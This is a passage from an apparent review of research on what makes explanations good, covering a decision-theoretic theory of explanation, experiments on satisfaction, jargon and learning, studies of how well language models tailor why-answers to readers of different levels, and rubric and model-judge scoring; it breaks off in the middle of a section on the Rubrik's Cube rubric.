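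Many useful remarks aren't explanations, so Harding and colleagues add the condition that an answer of the form "because X" is true only if X helped cause the event. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. Hearing about the pills might make this less surprising to someone who knew very little about pregnancy, but the pills don't explain it.

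Harding and colleagues illustrate the rule with an example in which Bob arrives late to meet his friends Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week. He thinks it equally likely that Charlie is cross only about the lateness or about both. While Charlie is out of the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross. The rewards are as follows.

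| Bob's apology | Charlie is cross only about the lateness | Charlie is cross about both |
|---|---|---|
| For being late | 1 | −1 |
| For both | −1 | 1 |

Suppose Charlie is cross only because Bob was late, and Alice has time to name just one cause. She says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew he was late, so it isn't obvious how the answer could help him. The theory explains how it could in three steps.

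1. **Bob takes the words literally.** "Because you were late" is true in both situations, so he still thinks they are equally likely. He might as well toss a coin, and his expected reward is 0. "Because you forgot the birthday" would be true only if both things were to blame, so it would lead him to apologise for both.
2. **Alice considers how Bob would react.** If Charlie were cross about both things, mentioning the birthday would earn Bob 1 instead of 0, so she would mention it. If Charlie is cross only about the lateness, mentioning the birthday would earn him −1, so she mentions the lateness.
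3. **Bob considers why Alice chose those words.** She would have mentioned the birthday if it mattered. He concludes that it doesn't, apologises only for being late and gets a reward of 1.

Without an answer, Bob's expected reward would have been 0. The explanation's score is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, even though it named a cause he already knew.

The score depends on what Bob believed beforehand. If he had already been 80% sure that Charlie was cross only about the lateness, he would have apologised just for that anyway. His reward would have been 1 with or without Alice's answer, so the same answer would have scored 0. This is how the theory accounts for why a good explanation usually tells people something new. Similar reasoning might apply to a reader's education, since an explanation can't improve the decisions of someone who doesn't understand it.

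Harding and colleagues argue that several familiar explanatory virtues follow from the rule and need not be assumed separately. Simplicity follows because longer messages take more effort to produce and understand. In another example, Bob's roommates Charlie and Dana have both been drinking his milk, and he wants to confront whoever did it. With the paper's rewards, and if Bob has no prior suspicions, naming both culprits is worth half a point more to him than naming one, so Alice should name both unless the extra effort outweighs that half point. On this view, extra causes are worth including when they would change what the listener does, which doesn't fit a general preference for either short or long explanations.

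The right level of detail also depends on the asker's purpose. Suppose a pigeon will peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet target. Someone who is about to buy more targets asks why. "Because it's scarlet" is true, but the buyer might conclude that crimson targets won't work. "Because it's red" is more useful to the buyer, since any red target will work.

Speakers often don't know how the listener will use the answer. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume that the listener wants to be able to change whether such an event happens. Suppose that a fire needs both a thatched roof and a drought, and that there is a drought 80% of the time but a thatched roof only 20% of the time. Changing the roof makes a difference only when there is a drought, which is 80% of the time. Changing the weather makes a difference only when the roof is thatched, which is 20% of the time. The speaker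 should therefore mention the roof, which is the rarer cause. If either cause were enough by itself, changing one would make a difference only when the other was absent, so the figures would swap and the speaker should mention the drought.

### How well the evidence fits the theory

The theory has its best support in the fire example. Harding and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people picked the rarer cause when an event needed both causes, and the more common one when either was enough. The theory predicts this pattern without having been built specifically to do so, which counts in its favor. However, the paper reports no new experiments, and its other examples rest mostly on intuitions about invented conversations.

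The experiments on readers' tasks are also consistent with the theory, since people usually gave higher ratings to explanations that suited their upcoming task. But the theory defines a good explanation by how well the listener performs afterwards, and Vasilyeva and colleagues measured only people's ratings. They had participants make predictions after rating each explanation, but only to keep the task in mind, and they didn't analyse the answers. People may prefer explanations that look useful for a task but don't help them do it better.

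Other results are harder to explain if listeners care only about usefulness. People did not value functional explanations more when the guessing game showed that functions were useful. And people who read about the landslide described earlier did not rate an explanation lower for including irrelevant facts, which should have seemed a waste of effort. Harding and colleagues could reply that these readers had no decision to make, or that a few extra words took almost no effort to read.

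Replies like these are a weakness as well as a strength. The listener's purpose can be as abstract as wanting to understand how to control something, so with enough ingenuity one could probably find a purpose that makes almost any explanation the best. Critics of van Fraassen's theory similarly complained that he put no limits on what could count as relevant. Harding and colleagues do better, because they require a real cause and state exactly how to calculate the score. But their theory is testable only when someone specifies the listener's beliefs, options and rewards before looking at the ratings.

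The theory also assumes that the speaker knows the true causes and wants only to help. In the worked examples, Alice knows what Bob believes and usually what he has to decide. A stranger on a forum or a chatbot that has received a single question has much less information about the person asking.

Harding and colleagues have worked out their account only for why-questions, since it depends on the meaning of "because". One could use the same subtraction to score an answer to "How do I stop my fridge humming?", by comparing how well people fix their fridges with and without the answer. That would need a different rule for which answers count as true, and none of these experiments tested such a rule.

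## Whether satisfying explanations teach anything

Harding and colleagues count an explanation as good if it improves what the listener does next. Most other evidence on explanations consists of ratings, which record whether readers liked an explanation but not whether it helped them. Ratings are a sound measure of quality only if readers also learn more from the explanations they like.

Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that people might find an explanation satisfying because it has taught them something, or that satisfaction might simply keep them asking questions, regardless of how much each explanation teaches them. They compare this to food. People might crave whatever their bodies need, or they might crave food regardless of its nutritional value and stay healthy only because craving makes them eat. Liquin and Lombrozo tested the first possibility, that satisfaction comes from learning, in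 five studies with 1,629 people.

### The feeling of having learned something

In one study, 184 adults each read four questions and answers from a children's book, such as why some stars explode. In another, 396 adults each read one explanation from an introductory textbook, such as why the angle of the Sun affects the seasons. Both groups rated how satisfying each explanation was and made seven other judgments about it, all on 7-point scales and in random order.

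The researchers put the seven judgements into one regression, holding fixed people's interest in the topic and how much they said they knew about it. They standardised the ratings, so a coefficient of 0.3 means that an answer rated one standard deviation higher on that judgement was 0.3 standard deviations more satisfying. The table leaves out simplicity, and an asterisk marks a coefficient that could be due to chance.

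| What people judged | Children's book | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| It taught me something new | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| There is something to be learned from it | 0.31 | 0.07* |
| It will be useful to me | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| It reveals a genuine pattern | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Answering took special expertise | 0.09 | 0.02* |
| It applies broadly | 0.01* | 0.02* |

In both studies, people were more satisfied when they thought they had learned something and could use it. Breadth made no detectable difference once the regression included the other judgements. In the children's book study, people also found complex answers more satisfying, but this relation disappeared when the other judgements were held fixed. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that people may partly mean "full of information" by "complex". If so, that could help explain why readers on Reddit liked complex answers.

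To test whether perceived learning causes satisfaction, the researchers varied it while keeping the explanations the same. They gave 101 people a fake test that supposedly identified the kinds of explanation each person learns from best. Participants then read ten explanations, each randomly labeled "high learning" or "low learning". Satisfaction was 0.24 standard deviations higher with the "high" label. The label had no detectable effect on how much an explanation reminded participants of a film or TV show, so participants weren't just giving higher ratings to everything.

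In the reverse test, a "high satisfaction" label also raised perceived learning, by 0.29 standard deviations among another 103 people. Perhaps each feeling strengthens the other, or perhaps people barely distinguish them. Either way, a random label can change satisfaction, so satisfaction can't depend only on what an explanation contains.

### What the tests found

The researchers measured actual learning in two ways. After reading a textbook explanation, people answered four multiple-choice questions, two about details that mattered to the explanation and two about details that did not. In another study, 320 people also wrote down explanations from memory, as if explaining to someone else.

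A program scored each recalled text by its similarity to the original. It represented the meaning of each word as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each text, and compared the averages. This method is crude, but its ranking of 100 recalled texts broadly matched one person's judgments of their similarity (rank correlation .52) and of how much understanding they showed (.41).

All of these explanations came from textbooks, so few can have been very bad. In the next study, 525 people therefore read a mixture of good explanations and bad ones, such as circular explanations, and recalled some of them. The coefficients below show how well each measure of learning predicted satisfaction.

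| Explanations | Measure of learning | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook (396 people) | Multiple choice | −0.04 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| Textbook (320 people) | Multiple choice | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.13 |
| Textbook (320 people) | Recall | 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Good (525 people) | Recall | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Bad (525 people) | Recall | −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.05 |

The largest coefficient for recall was only 0.12. If it were a plain correlation, recall would account for about 1% of the variation in satisfaction. The coefficient for perceived learning was 0.55 in the study with good and bad explanations. But people judged their own learning poorly in the first textbook study, where their multiple-choice scores didn't predict how much they thought they had learned.

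The tests were weak, which may be part of the reason. Four multiple-choice questions give only a rough measure of learning, and people answered only about 60% of them correctly in one study and 54% in the other. Nobody took a test beforehand, so some high scorers may have known the answers already. Recall tests have a different problem, since people can also remember false explanations. Liquin and Lombrozo think that asking people to use an explanation, for example to make a prediction, might show a closer relation between satisfaction and learning.

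On average, people found good explanations 0.46 standard deviations more satisfying than bad ones and recalled them 0.23 standard deviations more accurately. Within each group, however, which explanation a person found more satisfying was a poor predictor of which one they remembered better.

Some details also made explanations more satisfying without teaching people more. The researchers used explanations to which earlier psychologists had added facts from a more basic science, such as facts about the brain in an explanation of a psychological effect. Experts had confirmed that these facts explained nothing further. The added facts raised satisfaction by 0.10 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on recall. People thought the facts had taught them something relevant, and this belief statistically accounted for the whole increase in satisfaction.

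Satisfaction might still help people learn indirectly, by making them want to know more. People who found a textbook explanation more satisfying were also more curious about follow-up questions on the same subject (a coefficient of 0.32) and, less strongly, about unrelated questions (0.17). But the researchers didn't check whether anyone went on to learn more.

### Jargon and crushed candy

Jargon can also make an explanation more satisfying without making it more informative. Cruz and Lombrozo studied this in nine experiments with 6,698 people. Earlier studies seemed to conflict, because some had found that jargon made explanations more satisfying and others had found that it made them harder to understand.

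One topic was why some candy gives off light when crushed. The circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A second version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third replaced ordinary words with jargon and stayed about the same length.

Other explanations were complete, some with jargon and some without. According to the complete explanation of the candy, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that is later given off as visible light. *Minimal* explanations fell in between, giving only part of the mechanism.

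Between 733 and 737 people rated each kind of explanation on 7-point scales. The table shows how many points jargon added or took away, and an asterisk again marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon swapped in | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 0.68 | 0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
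| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Extra length can't be the whole reason, because satisfaction ratings also rose when jargon replaced other words. Jargon never made an explanation easier to understand, and usually made it harder. So the earlier studies don't really conflict, because those that found benefits had mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were.

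Circular explanations with added jargon were still less satisfying than real explanations without it. They scored an estimated 3.5 or so out of 7, compared with 3.9 for minimal explanations and 4.4 for complete ones. Different people rated each kind, so this comparison is rough.

Readers who knew a few of the terms might have learned something from the jargon. To rule this out, Cruz and Lombrozo made up words by rearranging the letters of real ones. In an explanation of why food waste in landfills produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis" became "dryholysis". Readers still found circular explanations more satisfying with the invented words than without them, and the same was true when the explanations were presented as social media posts.

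Even a single familiar word can have this effect. Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, asked students in Chile and Russia to rate statements such as "Alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen." A carcinogen is by definition something that promotes cancer, so the statement explains nothing. The students rated such statements higher than openly circular ones ("because it is a substance that promotes cancer"), by 0.9 points out of 7 in Chile and 1.9 in Russia. They rated real explanations higher still, by a further 1.4 points in Chile and 1.0 in Russia.

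Knowing the word's definition made no detectable difference, but the analysis included only 48 students from each country, too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Filling a gap or sounding like an expert

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice a missing step in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon supplies it. In one explanation, scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair" in bladder cells. A reader who doesn't know what that is may assume it links the candles to the cancer.

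To test this, they asked people to rate how much each explanation had gaps in it, then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the jargon's effect on satisfaction these ratings explained. In the experiment with social media posts, invented jargon lowered the gap ratings by 0.44 points, and each one-point drop went with 0.65 points more satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives about 0.29 points of extra satisfaction, which is practically the whole effect of the jargon. In an experiment with real jargon, the gap ratings accounted for 0.48 points of the effect and left 0.37 unexplained.

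The weak part of this calculation is the 0.65, which may be too high because the same people rated both gaps and satisfaction.

The extra satisfaction from jargon does not seem to come from the writer sounding like an expert, although Reddit readers did prefer answers that they thought an expert had written. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment, jargon raised perceived expertise for both circular and complete explanations, but made only the circular ones more satisfying. If perceived expertise were the reason, the complete ones should have become more satisfying too.

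This argument is good but not conclusive. Jargon raised perceived expertise more for circular explanations than for complete ones. Someone who has read a complete explanation can also judge it by its mechanism, so they have less need to rely on the writer's apparent expertise. So perceived expertise may account for part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

A satisfying explanation can also make the person giving it seem more expert. When Gittings and colleagues made a witness's explanation more satisfying without materially changing its content, mock jurors thought the witness more expert. Jurors who thought so were also more likely to reach a verdict in line with the testimony.

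Cruz and Lombrozo don't think finding jargon satisfying is necessarily irrational. A reader may take "base excision repair" as a sign that somebody understands the process, which is useful to know. In several of the experiments, jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. But satisfied readers may also stop looking before they find out how the process works.

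### Asking a follow-up question

If readers are satisfied because they overlook a gap, drawing attention to the gap should make them less satisfied. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of doing this.

The first was a follow-up question. People read and rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and rated it again. For the candles, the question was what dangerous chemicals do to the way cells replicate. The answer was in the complete explanation but not in the circular one.

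Before the question, people rated circular explanations about 0.95 points higher with jargon than without. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.55 points. The question did not detectably reduce the effect of jargon on ratings of complete explanations. We would expect this pattern if the question works by exposing a gap.

The second remedy was to have people write their own explanation. Afterwards, their satisfaction with circular explanations fell by 0.42 points if the explanations contained jargon and rose by 0.13 if they didn't. This cut the advantage of jargon from about 1.1 points to 0.5. When people who made a serious attempt had read an explanation with jargon, only 22% of the explanations they wrote contained any. Writing an explanation also made people somewhat better at predicting how others would rate it.

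Ratings of the explanations without jargon did not drop, so the drop isn't just a result of rating the same thing twice. But about half of jargon's advantage remained after either remedy. The researchers measured only people's judgements, so the remedies may correct an inflated opinion of an explanation without teaching anyone what it lacked.

Follow-up tasks also seem to work in teaching. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer, 2025) reports an experiment in which 244 physics students watched an explainer video, and some also had to apply its content to a new situation. These tasks reduced students' *illusion of understanding*, the mistaken belief that an explanation is correct and clear, that one has understood it, and that one needs no further teaching. The illusion fell by 0.69 standard deviations immediately after the tasks. That figure seems to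 describe a change within one group of 89 students, so the advantage over watching the video alone may be smaller.

A second experiment, with 175 students, compared these demanding tasks with easier ones that only required students to remember the video. Both kinds worked about equally well in the long run. Students who knew less physics beforehand were more prone to the illusion, which suggests that the people who most need an explanation are also the least able to notice what it lacks.

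### Directions to a treasure

A study of directions found that ratings and results agreed much better. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, drew 24 maps of a dungeon, each with a hidden treasure. Fifty people saw the full maps and wrote messages to help a partner who could see only their immediate surroundings. The 1,200 messages averaged 21 words and explained how to get somewhere, not why something happened.

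The researchers built a computer model that scores each message by simulating someone who follows it.

1. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, translates the message into guidance for a planning program. The guidance covers which moves to favor and which parts of the map to head for.
2. A simulated walker follows the guidance, with access only to the squares nearby. If the guidance is unusable or keeps leading to dead ends, the program asks the language model for a new translation.
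3. After several attempts, the program calculates the score.

In words, the formula is

Score = −α × (average number of new translations) − β × (steps in the shortest successful route) + γ × (share of attempts that reach the treasure),

where α, β and γ are weights. If no attempt succeeds, the formula uses the maximum number of steps allowed as the length of the route.

Suppose the weights are 0.1 for new translations, 0.02 for steps in the shortest route and 1 for the success rate. A clear message needs one new translation on average, has a shortest route of 20 steps and leads to the treasure in four attempts out of five. It scores −0.1 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.3. A vague message needs six new translations, has a shortest route of 45 steps and leads to the treasure in one attempt out of five. It scores −0.6 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −1.3.

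The researchers used the scores to choose a good, a medium and a bad message for each map. Fifty new people looked at the full maps and rated how helpful the messages were. Their ratings rose by about 18 points from each quality level to the next. Another 150 people searched for the treasure with one of the messages, and 50 searched without any. Having a message shortened the path by about eight steps on average, and each increase in quality level shortened it by about four.

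Once the researchers took the model's score into account, the number of words in a message made no detectable difference to its ratings, which suggests that raters weren't simply rewarding short messages.

Ratings and path lengths both followed the model's ranking, but this shows only rough agreement between them. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether people's ratings predicted path length among messages that the model scored alike. The messages also differed widely in quality, which made them fairly easy to tell apart.

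Fifteen messages got high ratings from people but low success rates in the simulation, and 19 got low ratings but high success rates. The 15 that people preferred were about twice as long as the others (35 words against 17), and 60% of them gave exact numbers of steps, compared with 16% of the others. One wrong step in such directions can throw off all the rest, even though they look careful. The researchers mostly blame the language model's translation, and they don't say whether people also got lost with these messages.

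### Why the ratings of directions did better

One likely reason is that the raters could check the directions. They had the full map, so they could follow a message and see whether it led to the treasure. Someone who reads that charged leptons collide inside candy has nothing to check the claim against. This is an inference, because no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

Each person rating directions also judged three messages for the same map, while people in the candy experiments read only one explanation of each topic. "Helpful for finding the treasure" is a more definite standard than "satisfying". The wide differences in quality among the directions probably helped raters too, since satisfaction also distinguished good explanations from bad ones in Liquin and Lombrozo's research.

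In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) found that people may be unable to judge an explanation even after acting on it. They asked 189 adults to decide when people in made-up cases should start claiming US Social Security benefits to receive the most money overall. After each of ten practice cases, participants saw the best age and how far off they had been. A third got no explanation, a third got an empty one that told them nothing new, and a third got a real one.

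Participants then decided ten more cases without explanations. Those who had read real explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, but not significantly smaller errors than those who had read none. They also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. After the test, participants rated the real and empty explanations equally satisfying.

These people had acted on the explanations and seen the results, so acting isn't enough by itself. The feedback showed them how far off they were, but not whether a better explanation would have helped, because each person saw only one kind. A rater with a treasure map, by contrast, can see exactly where a message goes wrong. If that is the important difference, people who used both an empty and a real explanation of the Social Security rules should find the real one more satisfying.

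## How well language models' answers to why-questions suit their readers

How much an explanation teaches depends partly on who reads it. A physicist already knows that air scatters blue light, and a ten-year-old can't follow a formula for the scattering. A language model can write a different answer for each, and Joshi and colleagues tested how well models did this. They showed readers answers from only one model, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

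The researchers started from the fifty questions that Sulik and his colleagues put to laypeople. They showed GPT-4 some of these as examples and asked for more, until they had 30,671. After removing duplicates and invalid or toxic questions by hand, they had three crowdworkers judge each remaining question, and kept it only if all three thought they could answer it with some outside help. This excluded questions such as why carbon atoms form four bonds in organic chemistry. The final set, ELI-Why, has 13,392 questions, with 6,217 about science and technology and 7,175 about other subjects, such as why countries have flags.

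Four models answered every question for three kinds of reader. The elementary prompt described someone with a basic American elementary school education, and the high-school prompt described a curious layperson. The graduate prompt described someone with a PhD in the subject who might use the answer to check facts or teach a class. All the prompts included an instruction to explain concisely, without greetings or ornamental words, because GPT-4 tended to add phrases like "playing in the park" to its elementary answers.

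For comparison, the researchers collected web answers to 40 of the questions, with one answer per question for each level. They looked for elementary answers on Explain Like I'm Five, high-school answers on blogs and pages for general readers, and graduate answers in journals.

### Matching the intended level

In the first study, people with at least a high-school education acted as educators. They read GPT-4's answers to 400 questions without knowing which reader each answer was for, and chose the level it suited. Three people judged each answer, and the majority decided its level.

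About half of GPT-4's answers matched the intended level, compared with a third expected from guessing. Of the 120 web answers, 79% matched, with a rough 95% interval from 72% to 86%, so the gap between GPT-4 and the web answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

Raters thought most of GPT-4's answers suited high-school readers, whatever level the answers were written for. An answer about blood types was written for elementary readers, but raters placed it at high-school level because it mentioned antigens. An answer about sweating was written for graduate readers and used words such as "homeostasis", but raters placed it at high-school level too. They placed a high-school answer about why the brain is folded at graduate level, partly because it used the term "gyri" for the folds.

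Some of the mismatch may have come from the questions. One rater placed the answer about sweating below graduate level partly because the topic was simple. Joshi and colleagues found that when raters judged a high-school or graduate answer to be elementary, the question tended to resemble one on Explain Like I'm Five. They suggest that GPT-4 oversimplified its answers to such questions. But raters may instead have considered any answer to a childish question elementary, and we can't tell which happened from the resemblance alone.

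GPT-4 also had less information than the raters about what the levels meant. The raters' instructions defined elementary school as up to fourth grade and listed terminology, examples, sentence structure and depth as things to consider. GPT-4's prompts included none of this, whereas the researchers who chose the web answers had devised the levels themselves. Better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

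### New to the reader and connected to what they know

The second study asked readers about their own needs. The participants were adults with no formal qualifications, young adults who had finished high school or a technical or community college, and graduates in physics or psychology. Five people from each group judged the answers to each of 40 questions.

1. The reader sees one of the three answers at random and decides whether it introduces a concept that is new to them.
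2. If it doesn't, they see the next harder answer, if there is one.
3. If it does, they decide whether the concept connects with something they already know. If so, the answer counts as informative. If not, they see the next easier answer.

On average, GPT-4's answers were about 20% less suited to readers than the web answers. This is a relative difference, so if GPT-4's answers had been informative to readers half the time, the web answers would have been informative roughly 60% of the time.

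GPT-4 did worse with more educated readers. Physics graduates found an answer both informative and written for their level only 19% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because readers stopped at the first informative answer. Someone who could have learned from all three answers would see the one written for their level first only a third of the time, and the other two thirds would count as mismatches.

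The test also penalised even good answers if they told readers what they already knew. A psychology graduate read that sleep repairs muscle, clears waste from the brain and strengthens memories, and called it common knowledge. Because the researchers had removed questions that laypeople couldn't answer, graduates probably knew many of the answers already.

The web answers were responses to the same questions, so this can't be why they did better. But a journal is a good place to find something a physicist hasn't heard, even if it doesn't answer the question. In the first study, the raters' instructions included a passage on why the sky is blue as an example of graduate-level writing. It attributes two thirds of the blue overhead to absorption by ozone, which would be new to many graduates. However, that figure applies when the Sun is on the horizon, so the passage doesn't explain why the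 sky is blue at noon.

Nobody took a test on what they had read, so the study measured something closer to perceived learning than to actual learning.

### What changed from one level to the next

Joshi and colleagues also measured the answers automatically. The table gives GPT-4's averages across the whole question set.

| Measure | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
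| Words per sentence | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |

Every measure moved in the right direction, but the levels overlapped a lot. Reading Ease had a standard deviation of about 14 points at each level, more than the difference between the averages of neighbouring levels. A score between 50 and 60 corresponds to the last three years of high school, and one between 30 and 50 to college. By this formula, even the average elementary answer was too hard for an elementary reader.

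The other models were Meta's Llama 3.2, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and a small version of DeepSeek R1, all far smaller than GPT-4. Llama and Qwen separated the levels somewhat more than GPT-4 did, with Llama's Reading Ease falling from 61 to 35 and Qwen's from 58 to 31. DeepSeek barely separated them (34 to 31).

Reading Ease was moderately related to the level raters chose (.43 on a scale from 0 to 1). Estimated reading time, which depends only on the number of characters, was more strongly related (.51). Raters may have taken length as a sign of difficulty, or the longer answers may have gone into more depth.

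The researchers then had Llama label each answer as mechanistic or functional. The next table shows the percentage it labelled mechanistic.

| Model that wrote the answers | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55% | 57% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 | 55% | 58% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 53% | 57% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 57% | 56% | 58% |

Three of the four models gave more mechanisms and fewer purposes for more educated readers. Joshi and colleagues connect this with research showing that young children often favor explanations that give a purpose. Length is another possible reason, since GPT-4's answers for graduate-level readers were more than twice as long as those for elementary-level readers and had more room for a mechanism.

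Whether GPT-4 gave a mechanistic answer depended much more on the subject of the question than on the reader. For science and technology questions, the share of mechanistic answers rose from 88% at elementary level to 93% at graduate level. For other questions, it rose from 26% to 38%.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because Llama had to choose only one label for each answer. GPT-4's graduate answer about why fruit sweetens as it ripens describes how a hormone speeds up the conversion of starch into sugar, and adds that sweetness attracts animals, which spread the seeds. The answer gives both a mechanism and a purpose, but Llama could record only one.

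### Whether the comparison was fair

Joshi and colleagues describe the web answers as the work of lay people because the researchers who collected them were not experts in the subjects. But experts had presumably written many of the texts, especially those in journals. Two researchers searched separately for an answer to each question, then discussed their findings and kept the most plausible answer. GPT-4 answered each question only once, and nobody edited its answers.

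The 79% and 50% figures therefore compare careful searching with one quick draft. This comparison helps someone decide whether to ask a chatbot or look for an answer themselves, but it doesn't show that people *write* better explanations than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also benefited from some selection in the second study, because the researchers used only answers that raters in the first study had matched to the intended level.

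Education is also a rough proxy for what a reader needs. A physics graduate may know no more than anyone else about why jeans are blue. Two readers with the same degree may want different things from an answer or have different foils in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg found that models don't infer foils quite as people do.

### Newer models

The closest studies of newer models used other kinds of question, so the ELI-Why figures do not show how current models perform.

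Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, took 363 questions from Stack Overflow about the languages engineers use to describe electronic circuits. One of four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Qwen3.5 or DeepSeek-V4) answered each question, and 19 hardware engineers compared the model's answer with the human answer the asker had accepted.

| Engineers' judgement | Human answer | Model's answer |
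|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 4.4% | 65.7% |
| Padded with unnecessary material | 5.8% | 69.1% |
| Better to read | 35.1% | 58.3% |

The engineers more often preferred to read the models' answers, even though they found most of them redundant and padded. They also judged that only about half of the models' answers covered everything in the accepted answer.

The engineers could see which answer came from a model, which may have influenced their judgments. They also counted an answer as redundant if it offered several solutions, though some askers might want a choice. Redundancy and padding were less common in answers to conceptual questions, which are probably the closest to everyday why-questions.

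*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations helped people reason. Eighty people each answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. They could see ChatGPT-5's answers, of which six were right and four were wrong. One group of 20 also read ChatGPT-5's explanations, and another group of 20 read explanations by experts.

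People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 55.5% for those who read the experts' explanations and 48.5% for those who saw only ChatGPT-5's answers. They also rated its explanations clearer than the experts' (4.40 against 3.70 out of 5).

Those readers agreed with 89% of ChatGPT-5's correct answers, compared with 68% in the expert group, and corrected 48% of its wrong answers, compared with 36%. So they weren't simply following the model, since merely persuasive explanations should have made wrong answers harder to reject. Still, they failed to correct more than half of the errors, and explaining why an answer follows logically is a different task from explaining why leaves turn red.

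The benefit also didn't extend to visual puzzles. In another of the paper's studies, 27 people attempted such puzzles, and their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw an AI system's answer. Adding an explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged (49%) but made them more confident. The explanations were either text by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or heatmaps from another system.

Human answers chosen for their quality don't always beat a model's. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters scored advice from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above top-rated Reddit comments on every quality they judged. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people preferred a model's direct answers to real ones from an online platform in 60% of comparisons, though they thought the model's answer looked less human in 93%.

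Language models may still be weak at tailoring answers to their readers. In *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026), judges gave ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek high marks for correct explanations but their lowest marks for taking account of what the student already knew.

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, had recent models write five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. They measured jargon as the share of words outside a list of 3,000 familiar ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning did best, but its share of jargon rose with each more expert reader for only 46% of the questions. The figure for GPT-5.1 was 5%.

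This is a demanding test, because five versions in random order would pass only once in 120 tries on average. The audiences were also similar, and a postdoctoral researcher may not need a much simpler answer than a senior researcher. When the audiences ranged from a child to an expert, closer to the levels in ELI-Why, Claude's figure rose to 80% and GPT-5.1's to 18%.

No readers judged these versions. But in a preliminary study, 16 people used a slider to switch between five versions written by GPT-5 mini, and 10 wanted the levels to be more distinct.

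## Scoring model explanations with rubrics and automated judges

Language models can write explanations much faster than people can read them, so comparing thousands of explanations requires a faster method than a panel of readers. One option is a *rubric*, a fixed list of criteria with rules for turning them into a score. Another is a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares explanations in place of people. Researchers often give the judge a rubric. This could plausibly work, since even GPT-3.5's choices between explanations of puzzling events matched people's fairly well.

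### From criteria to a score

A criterion has to be precise enough for different graders to apply it the same way. *GIM* (2026), a set of test problems for language models, uses criteria that are clear, test one thing each, can be marked as met or unmet, and don't depend on one another. "The answer is accurate and easy to follow" tests two things, so a grader wouldn't know how to mark an answer that is accurate but hard to follow.

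The simplest way to combine the criteria is a weighted sum,

Score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *x* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is how much that criterion counts. With a weighted sum, strengths can make up for weaknesses, so an answer that contains a false claim can still win on style. To prevent this, the author of the rubric can make some criteria compulsory, so that an answer that fails any of them fails altogether.

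*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a rubric with neither weights nor compulsory criteria settles only some comparisons. If answer A does at least as well as answer B on every criterion and better on one, A wins whatever the weights. But if A is safer and B is more concise, the rubric doesn't determine a winner. A model judge may pick one anyway without disclosing how it traded safety against concision. The paper calls this *silent value completion*.

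### Rubrik's Cube

In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues propose a rubric specifically for explanations. It defines three types of explanation, each of which includes everything in the previous type and adds to it.

| Type | What it must contain | What makes it good |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | A choice and a reason for it | Grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence |
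| Justification | The same, plus evidence | The same, plus plausible evidence |
| Argument | The same, plus emotional language or words that show the writer's attitude | The same, plus a clear stance |

Cohesion, unlike coherence, is only about whether the writer uses linking words such as "because" and "therefore" properly.

The grader answers a series of yes-or-no questions.

1. Does the explanation state a choice and give a reason? If not, it has no type and the grading stops.
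2. Does it have all six qualities of a good commentary? A single "no" makes it a bad commentary, and the grading stops.
3. Does it give evidence? If not, it is a good commentary. If so, it is a justification, and whether it is a good one depends on whether the evidence is plausible.
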